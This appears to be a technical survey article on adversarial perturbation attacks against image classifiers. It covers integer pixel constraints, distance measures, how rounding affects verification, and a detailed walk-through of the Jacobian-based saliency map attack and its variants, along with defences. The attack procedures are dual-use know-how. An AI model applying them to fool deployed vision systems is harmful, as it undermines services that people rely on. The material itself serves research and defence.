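# Discrete and Continuous Perturbation Attacks on Image Classifiers under Pixel Constraints

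## Digital images, classifiers and pixel changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", to a picture. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn their numerical parameters from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, with the alteration kept small by some measure. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also require that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a human, a condition most of the field takes for granted. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph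 of a panda, and the network GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon.

Attacks differ in the pixel values they can use. Some search over real numbers, so their results must be rounded to fit an ordinary image file, which cannot hold fractions. Others use only the whole numbers that a file stores, or set a pixel to the lowest or highest value available. Comparing these attacks requires knowing what the numbers in an image represent and how they are processed before they reach the classifier.

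### Stored images and rescaled arrays

A stored image is an array of integers. A greyscale image has one integer at each position, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Each integer is called a pixel value, while "pixel" alone means the position with all its channels. A pixel value usually has 8 bits, so it ranges from 0 to 255, and these 256 integers make up the pixel grid. The PNG file format allows from 1 to 16 bits per pixel value (W3C, 2003), but work on adversarial attacks generally assumes 8.

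Two collections of test images, MNIST and ImageNet, come up often. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixel values. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes, and the network Inception v3 takes them as input at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 pixel values.

A preprocessing step usually rescales the integers before the network receives them. The simplest method divides by 255, which maps 0 to 0 and 255 to 1 and places neighbouring grid values 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. There is no standard formula. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reports three others in common attack and modelling software: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the mean of the training images, where i is the stored value. A stored 200 becomes 0.784 under division by 255, 0.284 under the first of these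 three, 0.569 under the second, and 80 under the third if the mean is 120.

The step between neighbouring pixel values also depends on the scale, so the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret unless the scale is given. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values of a panda image by 0.007, which they describe as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a 0–1 scale, the smallest step would be about half that.

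The term "classifier" thus covers both the rescaling step and the network behind it. Many attacks work on the network alone and return an array of real numbers. Saving that array as an image file requires reversing the rescaling. Suppose a stored value of 200 is rescaled to 0.7843, and an attack raises it to 0.79. Multiplying by 255 gives 201.45, which an 8-bit file cannot hold. The value is rounded to 201, so the network receives 0.7882 when the classifier opens the saved file. Because rounding sometimes undoes the attack, Bu and colleagues separate "real" adversarial examples, which fool the network, from "integer" ones, which fool the whole system.

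### Outputs and derivatives

The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the class with the largest number, and people usually read the softmax outputs as probabilities.

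Softmax keeps the order of the class scores but distorts the distances between them. In an example from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), raising the smallest logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability practically zero, whereas lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0 can change the output completely. An attack that follows the logits can therefore choose different pixels from one that follows the probabilities on the same network.

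Many attacks use derivatives to choose which pixel values to change. They compute the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of one output, or of a loss, with respect to every pixel value. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired answer. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's parameters, which an attacker leaves unchanged.

The Jacobian is a table of the derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel value. For an MNIST classifier, with ten classes and 784 pixels, it has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built an attack on this table, which they called the "forward derivative", in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They illustrated it with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network returned 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37)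 and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in that region and is small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a slight change in the input has a large effect on the output.

A derivative describes only very small changes, though. If an attack uses it to select a pixel value and then changes that value from 0 to 255, the derivative may not accurately predict the effect.

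### Goals and access

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong label. Targeted attacks can be much harder. Carlini and Wagner ran a simple one-step gradient attack on Inception v3, and it succeeded on every image when any wrong label counted, on 2% when they chose the target class at random, and on none when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted and how the target was chosen. Papernot and colleagues also list a more modest goal, which is to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label without changing the label.

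Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Papernot and colleagues distinguish more levels of access. Their strongest attacker has both the network and its training data, while their weakest has only collected pairs of inputs and outputs and cannot choose the inputs. Their own attack needs the architecture and parameters but no training data.

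"Grey-box" access falls between white-box and black-box access. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term in his slides on attacker knowledge, and Bu and colleagues apply it to attacks that use an image service's formula for rescaling pixel values. They argue that an outsider who queries the service does not know this formula, so an attack that uses it relies on inside information and is not black-box. By that standard, they reclassified four published black-box methods as grey-box. Their argument seems right for services that accept image files, because the attacker cannot submit a real-valued array.

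### Four ways to measure a perturbation

If an attack changes four pixel values from (100, 150, 30, 200) to (103, 150, 26, 200), the perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). Attack papers use one of four distances to measure such a change.

| Distance | What it measures | Calculation | In grid steps | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed entries | two entries differ from zero | 2 | 2 |
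| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 | 7 | 0.027 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(9 + 16) | 5 | 0.020 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | the larger of 3 and 4 | 4 | 0.016 |

The L1, L2 and L∞ distances in the table come from one formula. For a number p, the Lp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows without bound. L0 shares the notation but is a count of the changed values.

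Papers differ in what they count for L0. Suppose the first three values in the example are the red, green and blue of one pixel and the fourth belongs to its neighbour. The attack then changes two values but only one pixel. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so they would report 1. They note that the attack of Papernot and colleagues counts each colour channel separately, which gives 2, and they doubt that a realistic attacker could alter one channel of a pixel but not the others. The two counts can differ by a factor of three on colour images but are the same on greyscale images such as those in MNIST.

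A smaller source of confusion with L2 is the "distortion" reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which divides the sum of squared changes by the number of pixel values before taking the square root. For the example above, the distortion is 2.5 grid steps, while the L2 distance is 5. The paper's distortion of 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6, because MNIST images have 784 pixels and the square root of 784 is 28.

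The distances can also rank perturbations in opposite orders. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 1 on the 0–1 scale. Moving every pixel value of an Inception-sized photograph by one grid step gives an L∞ distance of 0.004 but an L2 distance of about 2, so it is a much smaller change than the single pixel under L∞ and a larger one under L2. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the four distances perfectly matches human perception.

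An attack normally works within a budget, the largest perturbation it may make, measured by whichever distance it uses. The symbol ε usually denotes a bound on the change to each pixel value, and k a bound on the number of pixels changed.

### Real values, grid values and extreme values

The budget limits how much an attack may change a pixel. A separate rule determines which values within that limit the pixel may end on, and the literature has three families of such rules. For example, the earlier pixel with a value of 100 and a budget of 4 grid steps in either direction must stay between 96 and 104.

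An attack over real values can use any value between 96 and 104, such as 101.37. An attack over grid values can use the nine integers from 96 to 104. An attack over extreme values can use only 96 and 104, plus the original value if it may leave the pixel value unchanged. For all four pixel values, the grid allows 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations and the two extremes allow 16, while the real-valued attack has a continuum to search. Gradients can guide the search through this continuum, which makes it easier than it sounds.

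The word "extreme" has two senses. For an original pixel value of 100 and a limit of 4 steps, the interval extremes are 96 and 104, the ends of the allowed range. The full-range extremes are 0 and 255, the lowest and highest values an 8-bit pixel can hold. Moving the value from 100 to a full-range extreme changes it by 100 or 155 steps, so attacks that do this usually restrict how many pixels they change. For example, on MNIST, the attack of Papernot and colleagues adds 1, the full width of the 0–1 scale, to the pixel values it selects, and drops a pixel from the search once its value reaches 0 or 1.

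The full-range extremes, 0 and 255, are integers, so they always lie on the grid and need no rounding when they are rescaled and converted back, whichever formula the classifier uses. Interval extremes lie on the grid only if the budget is a whole number of steps. A common MNIST budget of ε = 0.3 is 76.5 steps, which falls halfway between two grid values, so Bu and colleagues replaced it with 76/255.

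The boundaries between the families are less clear than this suggests. Bu and colleagues classed 34 of the 35 methods they examined as searching a continuous domain, including SafeCV, which changes pixels only to their minimum or maximum value. Such a method stores these extremes in a rescaled, real-valued array, so it uses a continuous representation even though the pixel values it produces are discrete.

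A search over real numbers can also finish at the extremes for a mathematical reason. Suppose a class score depends on the four pixel values through fixed weights (2, −1, 1, −3), so that a perturbation raises the score by the sum of each weight times its change. If no value may move by more than 4, the best perturbation moves each value by the full 4 in the direction of its weight's sign. This gives (4, −4, 4, −4) and raises the score by 28, and no real-valued alternative does better. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the argument in general form. With n pixel values, weights of average magnitude m and a limit of ε on each change, the score rises by εmn, so in a large image many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. A neural network is not linear, and its best perturbation may well lie inside the interval, but they argued that networks are close enough to linear for the approximation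 to work.

Under an L2 budget, the best real-valued perturbation may not lie on the grid. If the perturbation may have a length of at most 5 steps, the best choice for the same weights is proportional to them, roughly (2.6, −1.3, 1.3, −3.9), which has no whole-number entries. The best perturbation on the grid, for example (2, −2, 1, −4), gains 19, compared with 19.4 for the real-valued one. This loss is small, but it may be enough to restore the original label if the attack stopped just past the point where the label changes.

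### Origins

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep networks; Wiyatno and colleagues point to earlier work against a spam filter. Work on image networks began with Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. They used L-BFGS, a general gradient-based optimisation method, to look for the perturbation with the smallest L2 distance that produced a chosen label, and let every pixel value take any real number between 0 and 1. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by +ε or −ε according to its sign. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues instead changed a few pixels by large amounts. Their attack turned MNIST digits into any other chosen digit 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the pixel values on average.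 In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to small L2 perturbations. They wrote that earlier work had largely ignored the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers, which had rarely mattered with changes as large as ε = 0.1. Their stronger attacks found much smaller perturbations, for which the requirement was a practical problem, so they rounded every result to whole-number pixel values before counting it as a success.

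## Whether an adversarial image must have integer pixel values

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding, but many later researchers did not. Whether they should have depends on what an attacker can deliver to a classifier. The argument for requiring whole numbers has four steps:

1. The attacker delivers an image file, for example by uploading it to a website.
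2. The file stores whole numbers.
3. The classifier decodes the file and rescales those numbers, so each pixel value can reach the network in only 256 different forms.
4. An array containing any other value cannot have come from a file, so fooling the network with it is not an attack on the classifier.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, use a garage to illustrate the argument for integer pixel values. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and can build a copy of it in a garage at home, where the copy will accept any real numbers. The deployed classifier, outside the garage, accepts only files, and white-box access gives the attacker no extra control over what enters it. For example, someone who knows the source code of a social network's automatic photo tagger still has to upload a picture in a format it can read.

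The rescaling step can hide the integer constraint, because the network receives real numbers. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) states that each rescaled pixel value must be a multiple of 1/(L − 1) between 0 and 1, where L is the number of levels a pixel can take. Attacks typically allow any real number between 0 and 1 while they search. This is harmless if the attacker afterwards changes the values to permitted ones and checks the label again. *DMS* (2024) includes that check in its definition of the problem, under which an attack succeeds if the network still gives the adversarial label to the image in the saved file.

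### The float32 rule at NIPS 2017

A competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference appears to set a precedent for real-valued attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) define a digital attack as one where the adversary "can choose specific float32 values as input for the model" (float32 is a 32-bit format for real numbers). They suggest that an adversary could do this by uploading a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly.

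Bonnet and colleagues say that assuming an attacker can inject any floating-point pixel value misconceives the threat. They ask why attack papers keep the values between 0 and 1 if an attacker could do this. They also argue that a file designed to be misread is an attack on image-loading software, a threat that ordinary security practice already covers.

Both replies seem right, but the competition did not let entrants supply float32 arrays. The sentence comes from a general survey of attack scenarios, and the rules appear later in the report. The code repository *targeted adversarial training* contains a copy of the competition's development toolkit, whose instructions required each attack to save its results as 299 by 299 pixel PNG files, which the defences then read. The organisers drew the budget for each batch of 100 images from 4, 8, 12 or 16 grid steps and clipped any larger change.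 Because these budgets are whole numbers, the clipping could not move a value off the grid.

The final round had 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, so having to produce image files did not prevent strong attacks, at least with budgets of several steps.

### Resizing, file formats and cameras

Many classifiers resize or crop an image before passing it to the network, and this can produce non-integer pixel values. If the software averages four neighbouring pixel values of 100, 100, 100 and 101, the network receives 100.25. Bonnet and colleagues reply that the resizing happens inside the classifier, so the attacker still has to alter the image before it enters the classifier.

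That answers the objection for the file, but resizing weakens the constraint at the network's input. In the example, changing one stored value by 1 moves the average by a quarter, provided the software keeps the fractions. A large file can therefore give the attacker finer control than a file at the network's input size. The attacker must still find stored integers that produce the desired average, and the proper test is to run the whole classifier on the file.

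File formats with more bits also make the grid finer. A 16-bit PNG has 65,536 levels, and one 8-bit step spans 257 of them. It would store the value 201.45 from the earlier example as the equivalent of about 201.451, while an 8-bit file would round it to 201. Rounding at 16-bit precision would rarely matter, but the attacker gains nothing if the service rejects 16-bit files or converts them to 8 bits.

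An adversarial image with whole-number pixel values is unchanged when saved as a PNG, which is lossless, but it may stop being adversarial when saved as a JPEG. Georgia Tech's *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* explains that the JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, lowers the resolution of the colour channels and converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients. It then rounds the coefficients, so the decoded pixel values may differ from the originals.

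For a JPEG, the attacker must work with a grid of coefficients. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, developed a rounding method for both JPEGs and files that store pixel values directly. They concluded that producing an actual image "is not a hard constraint", since their method added no extra distortion.

The argument's first step does not apply to printed attacks, because the attacker puts an object in front of a camera instead of submitting a file. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the values the camera records change with its angle, its distance and the light. The camera produces integer values even if the attacker's software computed fractions. Bu and colleagues accordingly say that rounding does not affect adversarial examples printed or shown on a screen. The perturbation has to survive much larger disturbances than rounding, and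 photographing it tests whether it does.

### Studying the network by itself

Some researchers study the network as a mathematical function, with no deployed system in mind. If they want to know how close an image lies to the boundary between two labels, they have no reason to consider only images with integer pixel values.

Every image with integer pixel values is also a real-valued array, so the smallest real-valued perturbation that fools a network is never larger than the smallest one that keeps pixel values integer. A real-valued attack that finds the true minimum therefore gives defenders a conservative estimate of the network's robustness, but it can overstate how strong the attack is in practice.

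Attack papers have seldom made this distinction. Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences, CVPR and one they call ECCV. (ECCV takes place only in even years, so they probably meant ICCV.) They found that 22 of the 25 papers (88%) proposed attacks whose outputs were not images. Two of the other three dealt with physical attacks, on motion estimation for self-driving cars and on object tracking. The third introduced DDN, a gradient attack that can round its result at every iteration. DDN was nevertheless compared in that paper with attacks that could use real numbers, which puts it at a disadvantage.

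The count covers a single year, but it shows how common the practice was at major conferences. The adversarial examples pictured in those papers also had to be converted to ordinary images for publication, and Bonnet and colleagues note that the converted versions may no longer fool the network.

They also say that checking whether an input is quantised would be the simplest defence and block most of these attacks. The check would reverse the rescaling and reject any input that did not give whole numbers.

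The check would be weak in practice, because an attacker can pass it by rounding, and a service that accepts only files never receives a non-integer value. The remark is more useful as a criticism of how researchers test defences. Bonnet and colleagues observe that defence papers measure ordinary accuracy on quantised images and robustness on unquantised ones.

Software libraries have not generally enforced integer pixel values either. The *attacks module* page in the documentation of CleverHans, a library of attacks, lists shared settings for the lowest value, the highest value and the size of the perturbation. These keep an array within range but do not make its entries integers. Bu and colleagues found a less obvious problem in another library, Foolbox. By default, the version they tested followed an attack with a binary search between the original image and the adversarial one to find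 where the label changes. That search can produce non-integer values even when the attack itself took integer steps.

### Consequences for verification

An attack searches for one input that fools a network, whereas verification tries to prove that no such input exists within a perturbation budget. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that an allowed input can fool. It is complete if it can always produce either a proof or a counterexample. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives α,β-CROWN as the leading example of complete verification. A verifier's result applies to a declared set of inputs, and all ten verification methods that Bu and colleagues examined used real-valued arrays.

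Suppose a network mislabels an image only when one pixel value lies between 100.3 and 100.6. A complete verifier could correctly return 100.45 as a counterexample for the network. But the deployed classifier receives only integer pixel values, and it labels the image correctly at both 100 and 101, so the counterexample does not show that the deployed classifier is vulnerable.

When many pixel values can change, rounding the counterexample may not show whether an adversarial grid image exists, because the rounded image may get the correct label while another grid image within the budget gets a wrong one. For an MNIST image and a budget of one step in either direction, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ grid images, or about 10³⁷⁴, far too many to check one by one. This is why Bu and colleagues say that verifiers such as Planet, MIPVerify and ReluVal, which are complete over real inputs, become incomplete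 for image classifiers. When they tested MIPVerify on 100 MNIST images, none of its counterexamples was still misclassified after rounding.

Ignoring the grid produces false alarms, but a proof of robustness does carry over to the grid, because the real-valued set includes every grid image within the budget. Floating-point error can still make the proof fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that verifiers typically assume exact real arithmetic, while computers use floating-point approximations, and the resulting errors can invalidate a guarantee.

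One way to avoid the false alarms is to include the grid in the verification problem. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, do this for binarised networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output one of two values. Integer programming finds the best solution to a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each input x, which must be a multiple of 1/q, they add a whole-number variable y and require:

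- y = qx
- 0 ≤ y ≤ q
- the distance between the altered input and the original is at most ε

For 8-bit images, q is 255 and y is the stored pixel value. Raising an L∞ budget from 4/255 to 4.5/255 has no effect, because each stored value is an integer and can still change by at most 4.

The program then maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. If the maximum is zero or less, no allowed grid image fools the network. The solver can stop before finding the exact maximum if it finds an image with a positive difference, which is a counterexample, or proves that the difference cannot exceed zero.

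The grid also lets Kim and Luedtke write the switching rule for each first-layer neuron exactly as a pair of linear inequalities. Each neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Since the weights are whole numbers and the inputs are multiples of 1/q, the sum can take only evenly spaced values, and the inequalities rely on the gap between those values.

Their improvements let them verify larger perturbations than earlier integer-programming methods could within a time limit. They mostly used L1 budgets, although the formulation also allows L2 and L∞. A mixed-integer program for an ordinary network could include the same grid constraint, but it would need one integer variable for every pixel value.

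Verification is still hard in general when the inputs are restricted to a grid. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard over continuous inputs, even for a network with one input and one output, and extends the result to discrete inputs. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. A computer could try all 256 values of a single 8-bit input, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

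## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues published what is usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is designed to make a classifier assign an image to a chosen class while changing as few pixels as possible. Its standard form sets every pixel it changes to 0 or 255, so the result needs no rounding. Carlini and Wagner complained that earlier work had ignored the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers, but they named JSMA as the exception.

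### The steps

A saliency map gives each pixel a score that estimates how much changing it would help the attack. JSMA starts with an image, a target class, a cap on the number of changed pixels and a step size θ. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Use it to score every pair of pixels still in the search.
3. Add θ to both pixels of the best pair. The standard θ is 1, so both pixels end at 1 (a stored 255).
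4. Remove from the search any changed pixel that is now at 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the classifier returns the target label, if the attack has reached the cap, or if no pixels remain.

Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking. A pixel whitened in the first round stays white even if later changes make whitening it redundant, so the attack may change more pixels than necessary.

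The attack recomputes the derivatives every round because each change to the image alters them. The score depends on only two quantities for each pixel: the derivative of the target class's output and the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. Two gradients supply both, so the attack does not need the whole Jacobian, even for a network with a thousand classes.

### Scoring pixels alone and in pairs

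Write *a* for a pixel's target derivative and *b* for the sum of its derivatives for the other classes. In the form of the attack that raises pixel values, the pixel's score is:

- 0 if *a* < 0 or *b* > 0
- *a* × |*b*| otherwise

The first condition rules out pixels that would lower the target class's output when brightened, and the second rules out those that would raise the combined output of the other classes. A pixel that raises the output of one other class can still score well if it lowers the rest by more in total.

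Suppose pixels A, B and C have the logit derivatives below. The attack scores a pair by adding the two pixels' derivatives and applying the same rule to the totals.

| Pixels | Target derivative | Sum for other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| A and C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.24 |
| B and C | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| A and B | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

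Pixel B has the largest target derivative of the three but scores zero alone, because brightening it also slightly raises the outputs for the other classes. It becomes usable when paired with C, because brightening C lowers those outputs by more than B raises them. The attack would choose A and C in this round. If A were already white and therefore excluded from the search, the attack would choose B and C.

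Papernot and colleagues search over pairs of pixels because they found that very few single pixels met both conditions, and that one pixel in a pair can make up for a minor flaw in the other. In their example, neither pixel qualifies alone. The first has derivatives of 5 and 0.1, and the second has −0.5 and −6. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both conditions and give a score of 26.55. Larger groups would offer more combinations, but the number to check grows quickly with group size.

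The score is only a rough guide because it uses derivatives to predict the effect of large changes and doesn't depend on how much a pixel can still increase. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but it gets the same score as a black pixel with the same derivatives and uses as much of the L0 budget.

The score determines which pixels to change, and θ sets how much to change them. Some later descriptions mix up these roles. For example, the formula in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) adds the score itself to the pixel value, whereas the original algorithm changes the pixel by θ.

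### Logits or softmax outputs

Papernot and colleagues define the score on the network's output probabilities, but in their experiments they used the derivatives of the logits, one layer earlier. They explain that converting logits to probabilities produces extreme derivatives, which made the saliency maps less accurate.

The choice also changes what the score measures. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so if brightening a pixel raises the target's probability at a rate of 0.3, the other probabilities must fall at a combined rate of 0.3. This means *b* = −*a* for every pixel. The two conditions then become one, and *b* adds no information to the score, which is *a*² if *a* is positive and 0 otherwise.

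Softmax outputs also remove the reason to search for pairs of pixels. A pair's score becomes the square of its summed target derivatives, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. A second pixel isn't needed to cancel the first one's effect on the other classes, because a change that raises the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes.

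Carlini and Wagner call the logit form JSMA-Z and the softmax form JSMA-F. The original researchers told them that later tests of defensive distillation used the softmax form. This defence trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. Training divides the logits by a "temperature", often 100, but the finished network runs without this division, so its logits are much larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for the undefended network. Softmax turns such large logits into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the derivatives become zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so JSMA-F cannot use them to rank pixels.

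JSMA-Z does not have that problem, but Carlini and Wagner report that it also failed on distilled networks. They attribute this to the attack treating all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted class. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits.

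The weakness is real, but larger logits alone cannot explain the failure, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 without changing the scores' signs or ranking. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) got the opposite result on their own distilled networks. On MNIST at a temperature of 100, the logit forms succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of images and the softmax forms on 0.1%. They set no cap on the number of rounds and counted only the easiest target class for each image, which may explain some of the disagreement.

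### When the attack stays on the pixel grid

JSMA is a discrete attack only because of its step size, θ. Setting θ to 1 or −1 moves every changed pixel to its maximum or minimum value, respectively. The algorithm runs on a rescaled array of real numbers and accepts any θ, so other step sizes can produce values that don't correspond to integer pixel values.

With θ = 0.1, each update changes a pixel value by 25.5 grid steps. A stored value of 100 becomes 125.5, which is off the grid, and then 151, which is on it. Setting θ = 26/255 would keep every value whole. Bu and colleagues therefore classify JSMA among the methods that search a continuous domain but can avoid the rounding problem through their settings. Carlini and Wagner describe it as an attack that sets values only to 0 or 255, which is accurate for the standard θ.

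Papernot and colleagues chose θ = 1 because smaller steps changed more pixels, not because of the grid. Wiyatno and Xu measured the trade-off on MNIST with the "maximal" form of the attack, described below. Full steps changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 distance of 3.04 and a success rate of 100%. Steps of 0.1, with each pixel's total change limited to 0.5, changed 31.5 pixels on average, with an L2 distance of 1.71 and a success rate of 98.2%. The limit of 0.5 is 127.5 grid steps, so a pixel that reaches it also ends between two grid values.

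Full steps also make the attack easier to detect, because isolated pixels at extreme values stand out. Zuo and colleagues used this to defend against JSMA on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their method looks for small groups of pixels with very high or very low values and fills them in from the surrounding image. A second network then compares the input with the repaired version to decide whether the input was tampered with. It detected 99.7% of the JSMA images. Filling in the suspect pixels raised the classifier's accuracy on successful JSMA images from 0% to 96.1%.

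### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a digit classifier based on LeNet, an early convolutional network. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the classifier label each image as each of the other nine digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. Since the attack changes two pixels a round, this allowed 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

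This test produced the 97.10% success rate mentioned earlier. Successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of pixels, or about 32 of the 784. The three sets gave almost identical results, with success rates between 97.05% and 97.19%, so it made almost no difference whether the network had seen the image in training. Each attack took less than a second. Raising the cap further barely increased the success rate.

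Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and 1 and 7 were hard targets. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that can only add white to a white digit on a black background. A 0 or an 8 already contains a lot of white that the attack cannot remove, and a 1 contains very little. Papernot and colleagues point instead to the number of changes needed to leave the original class, which was higher for the difficult pairs of digits, while the number needed to reach the target after that stayed about the same. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some classes.

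The adversarial distance predicts the difficulty of an attack from its first round alone. It is 1 minus the share of entries in the saliency map with a non-zero score. A distance near 1 means that few changes look useful in that round, and on average these cases were the hardest to attack.

In another test they started from a completely black image and let the attack whiten pixels until the network reported each digit in turn. For 0, 2, 3 and 5 the result was recognisable as the target digit, so at least some of the chosen pixels were ones a person would also associate with it. (Their study of how people read the altered digits belongs with the other evidence on visibility.)

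Carlini and Wagner later measured higher pixel counts for the attack on their own MNIST network. With a randomly chosen target, the logit form changed 56 pixels on average and the softmax form 45, compared with 16 for their L0 attack. Besides using a different network, they counted every success regardless of how many pixels it changed, whereas the original average of 32 excludes every case that would have needed more than 112.

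### Variants

The decreasing form of JSMA lowers pixel values. Its score reverses the signs, so a pixel qualifies if its target derivative is negative and the sum of its derivatives for the other classes is positive. With θ = −1, every pixel it changes ends at 0. In Papernot and colleagues' test of 9,000 attacks, it succeeded 64.7% of the time and changed 3.62% of the pixels. They suggest that some attacks fail because removing white pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. Some may also fail simply because most of an MNIST image is already black and cannot go any lower.

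Wiyatno and Xu added two forms of the attack that need no target class. The untargeted form changes pixels to lower the true class's score, and stops as soon as the predicted label is wrong. When it raises pixel values to do this, it applies the decreasing form's score to the true class.

The maximal form also removes the need to choose between raising and lowering pixel values. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class in both directions and makes the single change with the highest score, which may raise the classifier's output for a wrong class or lower it for the true one. It records earlier changes to avoid raising a pixel and then immediately lowering it. It too stops once the classifier assigns any wrong label.

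The table gives the average number of pixels each form of the attack changed on MNIST with full steps. Wiyatno and Xu obtained these figures on a network distilled at a temperature of 1. Distillation at this temperature offers no defence, and the network behaved much like their ordinary one.

| Form | Softmax outputs | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, increasing | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Targeted, decreasing | 16.9 | 44.5 |
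| Untargeted, increasing | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Untargeted, decreasing | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 15.3 |

The targeted decreasing form on logits succeeded on 99.1% of images, and all the other forms succeeded on every image. With softmax outputs, the maximal form changes about four fewer pixels than the basic increasing form, but Wiyatno and Xu describe the two as needing a similar number of changes on the ordinary network, where the maximal form averaged 14.9. The choice between softmax and logits matters far more for the targeted forms, where using logits roughly triples the number of pixels changed.

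These averages make the targeted forms look better than they are, because for each image Wiyatno and Xu kept only the target class that took the fewest rounds. An attacker could not know which class that was without trying all nine. The untargeted form needs only one run and changes about one pixel more on softmax outputs, so it is the better choice for an attacker who does not care which wrong label the classifier gives.

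The decreasing form did much better here than its original 64.7% success rate, probably because the rounds were not capped and only the easiest target counted. It also changed one pixel fewer than the increasing form, although Wiyatno and Xu found that the increasing form was consistently faster on the ordinary networks.

The same variant name can mean different things in different papers. Wiyatno and Xu use a plus or minus sign for the direction, so their "JSMA-F" is the decreasing softmax form. In Carlini and Wagner's paper, the mark is an ordinary hyphen, and the name covers the softmax form in general. Wiyatno and Xu also credit the logit form to Carlini and Wagner, but the original MNIST experiments used it.

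### The cost of searching pairs

For an image with n pixel values, the attack must score n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the first round. MNIST images have 306,936 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 pixel values and about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs, roughly 117,000 times as many. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶, about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, which is close to the total if each pair is counted in both orders.

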